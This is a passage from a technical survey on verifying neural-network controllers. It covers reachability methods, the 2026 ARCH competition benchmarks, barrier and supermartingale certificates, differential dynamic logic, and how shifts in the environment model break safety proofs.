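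The same difficulty arises with the smooth switches that blend one control mode into another, and it grows as the switches become sharper. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, changing to Chebyshev polynomials turned some "unknown" results into proofs. The gain depends on the plant's equations. For polynomial equations, the two methods gave identical sets in 280 paired runs. For sines and exponentials, the change lets a given degree handle a set at most twice as wide.

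### Accumulated error and the price of splitting

The enclosure at each step becomes the input to the next, so errors compound in two ways. The plant may stretch the enclosure's excess over the true set along with the set itself. The network's input set is also larger, which makes more neurons unstable and loosens the network's linear bounds. Everett and colleagues found that the sets from every method they tried became looser with each time step.

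Error in the analysis has more chances to accumulate when the controller acts more often. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the cells from which the aircraft was certain to stay on the runway. With one control decision per second, the proof covered 90 per cent of the cells. With ten it covered 76 per cent, and with a hundred it covered none. Controlling a plant more often normally improves its behaviour, so the decline is almost certainly due to the analysis rather than the aircraft.

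The researchers then modelled the limiting case of continuous control, in which a local linear model with an error allowance replaces the network, and covered 84 per cent. This figure appears less secure than the others because a network verifier has to check the error allowances, and the two verifiers they tried ran out of time or failed on about 80 per cent of the cells.

The standard way to tighten a loose enclosure is again to split the starting region. Fewer neurons are unstable on a smaller piece, and Taylor polynomials are more accurate there. Everett and colleagues measured the effect on a simple system with a position, a velocity and a ten-neuron policy. Without splitting, their method took 0.63 seconds, and the area of its computed set was about 850 times that of the smallest box around a sample of simulated states. With 16 pieces, it took 9.87 seconds, and the ratio fell to about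 21. Only the version with splitting could prove that the system avoided an obstacle and reached its goal within five steps.

In the running example, linear bounds need only one split, at 0. Both neurons are stable on [−1, 0] and on [0, 1], so the bounds are exact, and they remain exact because the state never changes sign. Plain intervals need many more pieces because they multiply the width of every piece by 1.5 at each step. Keeping the bounds within 1.2 requires cutting [−1, 1] into seven equal pieces for five steps and 49 for ten. With six variables that each behaved like this one, these numbers would become 7⁶ (about 118,000) and 49⁶ (about 14 billion). Splitting works well for a few variables and a short horizon, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with either. The pieces are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel, but parallel hardware does not keep up with this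 growth.

When the set is split also matters. Splitting the example's starting region at zero helps plain intervals for only one step. The piece [0, 1] leads to [−0.5, 1], which contains zero again, and the next step gives [−1, 1.25], which crosses the limit. Splitting at zero again before each step avoids this. Akinwande and colleagues built CLIPPER on the linear bounds and branch and bound of network verifiers, and it can also split the set at any step. On two benchmarks, with the same number of pieces, it produced final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting region, and took 15 to 25 per cent more computing time.

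Another way to save work is to compute backwards from the unsafe or goal states to find which earlier states lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis, aiming to depend less on the number of variables, and reports better performance than existing reachability methods.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH competition gives the clearest picture of these methods in use. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) competed on 12 benchmarks using the same hardware. Sasaki and colleagues describe the policies as fairly simple. Each has at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Apart from the networks that score aircraft advisories, none has more than six outputs. Verifiers that analyze a network without the system it controls can handle far larger networks.

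Running times vary widely between tools. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor settles at its target altitude, while CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds to prove the same property by cutting the starting region into 1,024 pieces. For a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach needed 67 seconds and JuliaReach 825, while CORA returned "unknown" after 6. These times exclude the work developers do to tune their tools' settings for each benchmark.

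Differences between policies can be just as large. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 seconds. The benchmark provides two policies with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the training algorithm used small sets of states instead of single states and adjusted the weights according to the policy's outputs over each set.

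| Tool | Standard policy | Robustly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s, 640 pieces | Proved in 22 s, 25 pieces |
| immrax | No result | Proved in 33 s, 225 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the robustly trained policy, and two tools could prove the property only for that policy. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, but the results favored the robustly trained policy with all four tools. A plausible reason is that the enclosures grow less when a policy's output varies little over a small set of states. Developers who intend to verify a policy can therefore gain more from changing how they train it than from changing tools.

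No tool has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the policy must keep the craft's speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target, for 40 seconds. The policy appears to do so in simulations, but the set of states that CORA computes grows far too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the rule, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. The narrow safety margin may matter at least as much. At the closest and fastest corner of the starting region, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, a margin of less than 2 per cent. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear rule after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198. Halving the range also makes the starting set smaller, so this result cannot separate the two explanations, but it does show that the rule's nonlinearity does not always prevent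 a proof.

The cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances an upright pole, is difficult because the policy makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA is the only tool that proved anything about it, and only after its developers cut the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40 per cent of its original size. The results table lists this as "verified", with an asterisk, but the proof covers less than 3 per cent of the original starting region by volume (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026).

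Little changed between 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 benchmarks and the same four tools, plus a fifth, NNV, that was absent in 2026. The four returning tools' verdicts were the same in both years. The main improvement was in speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model software cut the time for one proof from 232 seconds to 66 and for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

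The standstill partly reflects which tools entered the competition, since newer methods appeared outside it. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 suite, in a version where time advances in discrete steps. CLIPPER solved ten, proving six of the eight properties that hold and computing reachable sets for the other four problems. CORA solved eight. No tool in the comparison solved the remaining two problems, the quadrotor and the docking task. CORA did produce a proof for the quadrotor in the competition, but for the continuous-time version, which is a different closed loop.

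Reachability analysis can also be too slow to be useful. Taking 33 seconds to verify 5 seconds of flight is acceptable before deployment, but not if conditions change in the air and the system needs a new proof. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) say existing tools are often too slow or too conservative for training and for planning during operation. They propose a tool that runs in parallel and lets a training algorithm use its results directly.

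### Benchmarks with almost no disturbances

The competition's benchmarks mostly leave out changes in the environment. In 10 of the 12, the starting state is the only uncertain quantity. The wheeled-vehicle benchmark includes a disturbance, but it can change the vehicle's speed by at most 0.001 over the full 10 seconds, while the goal region allows a speed error of 0.3. The remaining benchmark, an aircraft that receives climb and descent advisories, lets the pilot choose among several accelerations at each step. The three tools run on it replaced this choice with a fixed rule, such as always taking the middle value, and one verdict depends on which rule is used.

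The methods can handle more uncertainty than the benchmarks include. They account for a disturbance with known bounds by adding one more set at each step, and Everett and colleagues included both sensor noise and disturbances in 2021. They computed 12 steps of a quadrotor's flight under such noise in about 5 seconds, using a model with six state variables. The benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well current tools handle uncertain environments, and good results on them do not show that a policy would stay safe in a slightly different environment.

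Disturbances also make loose enclosures a bigger problem. Suppose that in the running example w may take any value between −d and d at every step. The true system stays within 1.2 for five steps as long as d is at most about 0.60. Linear bounds with slope 0.5 turn a set of radius r into one of radius 0.75r + d, and can prove safety only up to about d = 0.31. The looseness of these bounds did no harm when w was 0, but here it roughly halves the largest disturbance for which safety can be proved.

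## Invariants and certificates for safety without a time limit

A reachability proof covers only a fixed time horizon. In the cruise-control benchmark the horizon is 5 seconds, but a car journey can last hours. Adding more steps does not solve this, because the computed sets usually get looser at each step and journeys have no fixed length. Another approach is to look for a set of states that the closed loop never leaves.

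### One step that covers all steps

An *invariant* is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. To prove that a set is invariant, a verifier only needs to show that every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step. If the system is in the set now, it will still be there after one step, then after two, and so on. A one-step check over a bounded region therefore covers an unlimited time horizon. An invariant proves safety if it also contains every starting state and no unsafe state.

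In the running example, the safe region |x| ≤ 1.2 is an invariant. The closed loop halves the state, so it maps this region into |x| ≤ 0.6. If a disturbance of size up to d acts at every step, the magnitude of the next state is at most 0.6 + d, and the region remains invariant as long as d is at most 0.6. Extending the guarantee from five steps to an unlimited horizon lowers the disturbance limit only slightly, from about 0.603 to 0.6.

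Loose bounds also do less harm, because their error enters once instead of at every step. The linear bounds with slope 0.5 keep the next state within 0.9 + d, which proves invariance for d up to 0.3 with a single step of computation. In five steps of reachability analysis, the same bounds worked for d up to about 0.31.

The safe region is usually not invariant. A car one metre from a wall and approaching it at 30 metres per second is still safe, but it cannot stop in time. An invariant has to exclude such states. If the brakes deliver a deceleration b, the distance to the wall must be at least v²/(2b), where v is the speed. The policy must also brake early enough to keep the car in states that meet this condition. A person or a program therefore has to find a suitable set of states before a verifier can check it.

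### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

A *barrier certificate* describes an invariant by means of a function B that assigns a number to each state. The invariant consists of the states where B(x) ≤ 0. For a plant that moves continuously, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

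1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B is falling as the system moves.

The rate of change in the third condition is ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)), the gradient of B multiplied by the velocity of the state under the policy. A run starts where B ≤ 0 and could become unsafe only by crossing the boundary B = 0 upwards, which it cannot do because B is falling there. Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* that the states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an over-approximation of all the states the system can reach. Obtaining this over-approximation does not require solving the equations of motion.

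In discrete time, the state can jump over the boundary, so the third condition must cover every state in the set: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 at the next state. The faulty policy with the narrow spike would pass a check of the boundary alone. With B(x) = |x| − 1.2, the boundary states 1.2 and −1.2 lead safely to 0.6 and −0.6, but x = 0.9, well inside the set, leads to 1.95, which is outside it.

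A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system is safe and also that it settles at a target state. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step, as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. In the running example without disturbances, V(x) = x² works because each step halves x, which divides V by four. With disturbances of up to 0.1, V is certain to fall only while |x| is above 0.2, so the proof shows that the state approaches the range [−0.2, 0.2] but not that it reaches 0.

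If a Lyapunov function V decreases along trajectories everywhere in the set where V(x) ≤ ρ except the target, that set is also invariant. V(x) − ρ is then a barrier certificate, provided the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

### Learning a certificate

Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A *learner* proposes a candidate that meets the conditions at sample states, and a *verifier* checks whether the conditions hold over the whole region. If a condition fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its samples before trying again.

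In the running example, suppose the learner has to choose c in B(x) = |x| − c. It first proposes 0.9, and the verifier returns the starting state x = 1, where B is positive. The learner then proposes 1.3, and the verifier returns x = 1.25, an unsafe state where B is negative. The third proposal, 1.1, meets all three conditions. FOSSIL, a widely used tool, follows the same procedure with a neural network as the learner and an SMT solver as the verifier.

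The counterexample loop may never finish, and if it doesn't, the cause could be an unsafe system or a poor search. Li and colleagues say the loop also typically needs a specially designed starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They recommend *certified training*, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so that training improves the worst case over a small region instead of the value at a sample. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

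Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. Their training loss uses zonotope enclosures to measure how far the three conditions are from being satisfied, so a loss of zero proves that they hold. They tested the method on 13 systems with up to nine state variables, using ten random initialisations for each, and every run succeeded. FOSSIL succeeded in 70 per cent of runs on a linear system with six variables and 80 per cent on one with eight. On the eight-variable system it took 48 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for the new method. However, FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one that it solved in 0.1 seconds and the new method solved in 19.

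The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable certificate network for each system. For a linear system with four variables, the simplest network always worked, while two deeper ones succeeded in only 30 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the settings. For one nonlinear system, the simplest network never worked. The 13 systems are plain differential equations with no policy network, so the results do not show how much time a learned policy would add.

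In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model replaces the learner and proposes a certificate as a formula, which SMT solvers and the proof assistant Lean then check. In one example, the boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. SMT solvers confirmed three of the four conditions, but the best available solver ran out of time on the last, which contains a cosine. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof of that condition.

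The method certified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the language model had one try and no feedback. For 22 of the 81, SMT solvers alone could not complete the proof. Where a system needs a controller, the language model writes both the controller and the certificate as formulas. This avoids the harder task of finding a certificate for an already trained neural network.

### Checking the conditions with network verifiers

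The third condition is the most difficult to check, because it contains the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion together. For a continuous plant it also contains the gradient of the certificate. α,β-CROWN can bound all of these as one large function. It accepts only boxes as input regions, though, while the set where V(x) < ρ normally has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues get round this by checking the following statement for every x in a box around the set:

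either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is in the box.

States outside the curved set satisfy the first part automatically, so the verifier has to prove the second part only for states inside the set. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would be simpler, but that condition often fails even when the certificate is valid.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to the gradient of the certificate network. The program divides the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and splits any piece where the bounds are inconclusive. The paper compares the program with dReal, an SMT solver for general nonlinear functions, on identical networks. Each row of the table is a different system.

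| Neurons per layer of the certificate | Linear bounds | Pieces examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | Not applicable |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster in the two cases that both methods finished. The last row took far longer than the fourth despite its much smaller network, so verification time depends on the system and the shape of its safe region as well as the size of the certificate.

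These results concern *control barrier functions*, which are weaker than the certificates described above. A control barrier function proves that at every state in the set some permitted action keeps the system in the set, but not that a particular policy takes that action. For the policy with the spike, a safe action exists at every state in [−1.2, 1.2], but near x = 0.9 the policy does not take a safe action. To certify a given policy, the condition must include that policy's action, which adds a second network to the expression.

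### When disturbances are random

Sometimes no useful invariant exists, because a long enough run of bad luck can always lead to failure. Suppose that in the running example the motor reverses the command's sign with probability 0.1, independently at each step. Each reversal multiplies the state by 1.5 instead of 0.5. From any state other than 0, enough reversals in a row lead out of the safe region, so no proof can rule out failure, but a proof can still give an upper bound on its probability.

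The tool for this is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. Let W be a function of the state with this property that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Then

probability of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ W(x(0)).

The bound holds because the average of W over all runs, with each run stopped at its first unsafe state, cannot rise above its starting value W(x(0)). Each failed run ends with W at least 1, so the share of failed runs cannot exceed W(x(0)).

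For the faulty motor, W(x) = |x|/1.2 is a valid certificate because its expected value is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6 at each step. From x = 1, it gives an upper bound of 83 per cent on the probability of failure. The fifth power of W is also valid, with a factor of about 0.79, and lowers the bound to 40 per cent. The true probability is about 10 per cent. All three figures are for an unlimited horizon, and how close the bound is to the true probability depends heavily on the choice of certificate.

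Noise that never fades can rule out a useful safety bound over an unlimited horizon. If normally distributed gusts act on the vehicle at every step, each step carries at least some fixed chance of a gust large enough to push it out of the safe set. One eventually will, so the only valid upper bound on the probability of leaving is 1. For a finite horizon of T steps, a common remedy is to let the expected value of W rise by up to a constant c per step. The bound then becomes W(x(0)) + cT, which grows with T.

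Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many training algorithms estimate a *value function*, which gives the expected total future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If the reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the value never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and it rises on average as the system approaches the goal. The difference between 1/(1 − γ) and the value therefore falls on average. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards this difference is a valid supermartingale certificate, including for goals such as visiting a place again and again.

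Their certificates establish that a property holds with probability 1, so they would not give a figure such as the 40 per cent above. The theorem also assumes that the policy already has the property. The experiments used exact value functions for a small grid world. An approximate value function learned by a network would be only a candidate, and a verifier would still have to check it.

### From a safe envelope to a safe network

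Control engineers have worked out safe rules for many plants, such as how much distance a car needs for braking. Differential dynamic logic, the formal language mentioned earlier, lets engineers reuse this knowledge. The method begins with a *control envelope*, which specifies all the actions a controller may take in each state without choosing among them. A proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it.

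Prebet and colleagues explain the method with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position p on a line and must keep p > 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and does so at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any velocity with

p + Tv > 0.

The position stays between p and p + Tv until the next decision. Both are positive, so the car stays safe and the next decision also starts from p > 0. Therefore, p > 0 is an invariant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can confirm this for every positive T and any number of decisions, even at irregular intervals.

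A procedure called ModelPlex then uses the envelope to derive a condition on the values before and after each decision. The decision must leave the position unchanged, reset the clock that measures the time since the last decision, and set a velocity v⁺ such that p + Tv⁺ > 0. The safety proof applies to any program whose every decision meets this condition. Engineers can check each decision against the condition during operation.

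VerSAILLE, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead proves before deployment that the network always meets the condition. For the simple car, the network verifier has to show that

if p > 0, then p + Tπ(p) > 0.

This is a one-step property of the network. The envelope proof already covers the equations of motion and the unlimited time horizon, so the verifier does not have to.

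The policy from the running example outputs −p when p is positive, so the condition becomes (1 − T)p > 0. It holds if the controller reacts in less than a second and fails otherwise. The envelope proof is valid for any reaction time, so if T changes, only the network check has to be repeated. But as with the robot that drives towards a wall, the condition has no margin for rounding errors near p = 0.

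Realistic envelopes lead to conditions that are harder to verify. Braking distance, for example, depends on the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore also developed Mosaic, which divides a polynomial condition into linear queries for existing verifiers and uses exact reasoning where the linear approximation is inconclusive. They applied it to cruise control, steering and vertical collision avoidance for aircraft. For the aircraft networks, they proved safety without a time limit in some scenarios and listed all the regions containing counterexamples in others.

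As in the highway-driving study, a counterexample here is an action outside the envelope, which may not lead to a crash. A narrower envelope rules out more harmless actions, so engineers try to find the most permissive envelope they can prove safe.

### A controller for antibiotic doses

The antibiotic vancomycin has a narrow safe range. Too little fails to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to choose a dose every 12 hours, based on the drug concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They aimed to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however long the treatment lasts.

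In their model, the concentration due to one dose rises to a peak and then declines. The property of the network is that, whenever the current concentration c is within the limit,

c + (peak concentration from the new dose) ≤ limit.

For a given patient, the peak is proportional to the dose, so the property is linear and the network verifier Marabou can check it. A proof in Rocq, another proof assistant, shows that the property is sufficient to keep the total within the limit indefinitely. When a new dose is due, all earlier doses are past their peaks, so their combined effect can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again. The argument requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak.

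The theorem has a gap at the start of treatment. Its total counts only the drug that the controller has given, so any drug already in the patient's blood affects the first dose and is then ignored. Including what remains of that earlier drug in the total would probably close the gap, since the amount only declines. Rocq also accepts the verifier's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the proof.

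The study demonstrates a method and is far from a usable medical device. It models the body as a single well-mixed volume and uses training data from a simulation. It does not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The property sets only an upper limit, so a network that always gave almost no drug would satisfy it.

### What certificates cost

Checking a proposed certificate is often much easier than finding one. In an online driving task that needed new certificates as the car moved, FOSSIL produced a valid one 78 per cent of the time. Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues raised this to 99 per cent by first training another network to propose candidates, which took 10 hours of computation. The logical approach instead usually requires an expert to design the envelope and guide its proof.

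A certificate also depends on the model of the dynamics, because the condition on how the system moves uses that model. In the running example, the proof that |x| ≤ 1.2 is invariant uses the factor 0.5 by which the plant multiplies the action. If the actual factor were 2.1, each step would multiply the state by −1.1, and the vehicle would eventually leave the safe region from any starting state except 0. This invariant has a wide margin and would still hold under smaller errors, but certificates do not generally have such a margin unless their conditions require one.

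The dosing controller depends on its model in the same way. Suppose a patient absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour. According to the model, the drug's concentration then peaks at 77 per cent of the level it would reach if the body absorbed the whole dose at once. If the kidneys weaken and the elimination rate halves, the peak rises to 85 per cent. A dose that the proof allowed with a peak exactly at the concentration limit would now exceed that limit.

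An invariant requires the model to stay accurate for as long as the system runs, rather than just the 5 seconds covered by a 5-second proof. Over that time the system itself can change. For example, a patient's kidney function can change during a course of treatment, and brakes wear out over the life of a car.

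## The environment model as a premise of the proof

To conclude that a real vehicle will stay safe, an engineer needs a theorem about the model and evidence that the vehicle and its surroundings meet the theorem's conditions. A verifier can provide the theorem but not the evidence, because it analyzes only the model.

The proof for the running example assumes that the plant has a *gain* of 0.5, meaning that it multiplies the action by 0.5. Suppose the vehicle in service has a gain of 2.2, perhaps because a mechanic fitted a more sensitive steering system. The policy still outputs −x, so the next state is x − 2.2x = −1.2x. Each correction therefore overshoots the middle of the lane by more than the error it was meant to remove. From x = 1, the vehicle moves to −1.2, which is still within the limit, and then to 1.44, which is outside it.

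After the environment changes, the old proof still holds for the model it was based on. Running the verifier again on that model would produce the same result, so no further work on that model could reveal that it no longer matches the environment.

### Five premises and the shifts that break them

The conditions that connect a theorem to a deployed system fall into five groups. A different kind of environment shift breaks each of them.

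| Premise | Shift that breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts inside the region X0 | Starting-state shift | Cruise control takes over 60 metres behind the lead car, but the proof assumes at least 79 |
| The plant obeys the modelled equations, and disturbances stay within their bounds | Dynamics shift | The gain is 2.2 instead of 0.5 |
| The policy receives the observations that the model predicts | Observation shift | A distance sensor reads 5 metres too high |
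| Other agents act only as the model allows | Agent shift | The lead car brakes harder than the model assumes |
| The policy acts at the modelled times | Timing shift | A command arrives 0.3 seconds late |

Different kinds of shift can have the same effect. Suppose each step in the running example lasts one second and the vehicle moves sideways at speed 0.5u. If the onboard computer stalls and holds every command for 4.4 seconds, each decision multiplies the state by 1 − 0.5 × 4.4 = −1.2, exactly as a gain of 2.2 does. Someone who saw only the vehicle's position at each decision could not tell whether the dynamics premise or the timing premise had failed.

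The reliability of the timing premise depends on the hardware. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran very small networks on a microcontroller. The time per decision varied by less than 25 billionths of a second and never exceeded 2.6 per cent of the control period. A model with a fixed period describes such a system almost perfectly.

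Timing is less regular on processors that run several tasks at once. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) considers controllers that miss their sampling period because other tasks interrupt them, and points out that a design for the nominal period then gives no robustness guarantee. For linear plants, it specifies a bound on the timing variation and ensures stability for every sequence of delays within that bound.

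A suitable bound on delay can be hard to find. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes a driving agent whose time from perception to action has a long-tailed distribution, in which large delays are rare but not negligible. If a proof assumes a low bound, some delays will exceed it, but with a high bound the car may have to drive slowly and brake early all the time to satisfy the safety rule.

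### Shifts inside and outside the model's bounds

A guarantee still holds after a shift if the new conditions stay within the bounds the proof assumed. As the previous section showed, the region |x| ≤ 1.2 in the running example is invariant for any disturbance between −0.6 and 0.6. That proof covers a steady wind of 0.5, even if the vehicle met nothing nearly that strong in testing. The first proof assumed w = 0, so it does not cover even a wind of 0.1.

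A shift outside the bounds removes the guarantee, but the system may still be safe. With a gain of 1, the policy brings the vehicle to the middle of the lane in one step, which is better than the modelled behaviour. The proof for a gain of 0.5 covers neither this vehicle nor the one with a gain of 2.2, although only the second is dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that when a system leaves its verified region, the original conditional claim no longer applies, but recovery may still be possible.

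### Two verdicts that depend on one modelling choice

In the 2026 ARCH competition, whether the single-pendulum property held depended on one premise, how often the network updates the torque. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and the policy must bring it to within 1 radian by 0.5 seconds and keep it there until 1 second has passed. The specification requires the network to choose a new torque every 0.05 seconds and hold it in between. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the property for this closed loop. As in the cruise-control benchmark, immrax modelled the network as reacting continuously. Under that model the property is false, because a pendulum that starts at the largest angle and velocity is still more than 1 radian from upright after 0.5 seconds.

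These verdicts do not contradict each other, because they are about different closed loops. Reacting faster can also make the policy fail in the running example. If the vehicle holds each command for a full second, its distance from the middle of the lane halves in that time. If the policy adjusts the command continuously, the correction weakens as the vehicle approaches the middle, and after one second the distance is still e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, of its starting value. From x = 1, a rule that requires |x| to be at most 0.55 after one second would hold for the sampled controller and fail for the continuous one. The pendulum may miss its deadline for the same reason, though Sasaki and colleagues do not give a cause.

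The other reversal comes from changing how the pilot is assumed to behave. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a set of small networks advises a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or carry on. Another aircraft flies level between 129 and 133 feet below. In one version, the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. When the advisory is not to descend, the pilot may pull up at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the separation stays above 100 feet if the pilot always chooses the middle value, but both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closest together.

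The benchmark's equations are simple enough to check this by hand. Assume that the aircraft start 129 feet apart and that the networks tell the pilot to stop descending from the first second. The separation in feet is then:

| Acceleration | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7g/24 (middle) | 111.2 | 102.8 | 103.8 |
| g/4 (worst) | 110.5 | 100.1 | 97.7 |

A pull 14 per cent weaker is enough to change the result from safe to unsafe. The specification requires safety for every choice the pilot may make, so the property as written is false. JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration, so its "verified" result covers only an easier problem. The violation is less serious than it sounds, because the rule checks only vertical separation and after three seconds the aircraft are still 22 seconds away from losing horizontal separation.

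Real pilots may not follow either rule. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that a pilot may respond late, or may be accelerating in the opposite direction when an advisory arrives. The competition's model also allows a narrower range of accelerations than the original. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which introduced VerticalCAS, let a pilot who is clear of conflict accelerate at up to 10.7 feet per second squared in either direction, while the competition's limit is about 4.

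Julian and Kochenderfer state that their guarantee holds only if the aircraft obey the modelled limits. They also widened those limits until they could no longer prove safety. This is more useful than a single pass-or-fail result because it shows an operator how much variation between pilots the proof allows.

### Model errors on real hardware

When the dynamics premise is false, a controller that works in simulation can fail on the physical machine. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two networks of the same size to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart, one on a simplified linear model without friction and the other on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment. Both networks succeeded in simulation. On the real cart, the network trained on the simplified model failed in three of five runs, twice within about five seconds, and in the other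 two the cart shook constantly. The network trained on the detailed model kept the pendulum upright even when taps moved it by up to about 14 degrees.

Before the laboratory runs, Xu and Tran had also simulated the first network on the detailed model. It balanced the pendulum there too, although the cart strayed slightly past its limit of 0.2 metres. So the detailed model was accurate enough to predict how the second network would behave on the real cart, but not the first. Friction on the cart may be one reason. In a sensitivity analysis of 12 physical parameters, it ranked fifth in its influence on the first network's closed loop and ninth for the second. The researchers had to estimate this friction from measurements, and an error in the estimate would affect the first network more. The accuracy an environment model needs therefore depends on the policy, and a proof based on the detailed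 model could be a good guide to how one network behaves on a machine but a poor guide to how another does.

Policies that do better in verification can do worse in reality. Cao, Curcio and colleagues trained some quadrotor policies as plain neural networks and others as networks that add corrections to a conventional linear controller, which engineers had derived from an approximate model of the aircraft. They used statistical verification, which is weaker than proof, to establish with 99 per cent confidence that a policy fails in at most 1 per cent of simulated scenarios.

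The combined policies passed at all five network sizes, while the plain ones failed at the smallest. The researchers then flew the best policy of each kind at 50 and at 100 decisions per second. The plain policy completed its waypoint course, but the combined policy crashed at both rates.

Cao, Curcio and colleagues blame the linear controller, which performs much worse when the aircraft differs from its model. In a more realistic simulator, based on the manufacturer's model, the combined policy had done better than the plain one. The flights show that passing verification in simulation is a poor basis for choosing between policies if the simulated dynamics are wrong, but there were too few flights and policies to show that plain networks transfer better in general.

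### A highway controller with two descriptions of its environment

In the study by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer mentioned in the first section, a verifier found thousands of unsafe decisions in a highway-driving network. The study is also the most detailed account of a mismatch between the environment a policy was trained in and the one its proof assumes. The task came from a research challenge that provided a written specification and a simulator, highway-env, which were supposed to describe the same highway.

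Prebet and colleagues built their formal model of the two cars from the specification. The following car's controller must make a decision at least every T seconds, but not at regular intervals. Its brakes deliver a deceleration somewhere between a guaranteed minimum b and a maximum B. The researchers proved that a suitable controller can avoid a collision for an unlimited time, provided that the cars are not already in contact and

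x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B),

where x₁ and v₁ are the following car's position and speed, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The two fractions are stopping distances. The condition requires that a gap remain even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible and the following car brakes as weakly as its brakes may act.

The simulator differed from the specification in at least five ways.

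| | Specification | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" action | Slows the car | Lowers a target speed |
| Braking force | May be as weak as b | Always B |
| Car ahead | May brake hard at any time | Very rarely brakes hard |
| Starting states | All that meet the condition | Apparently a small subset |
| Motion | Continuous | Calculated in short time steps |

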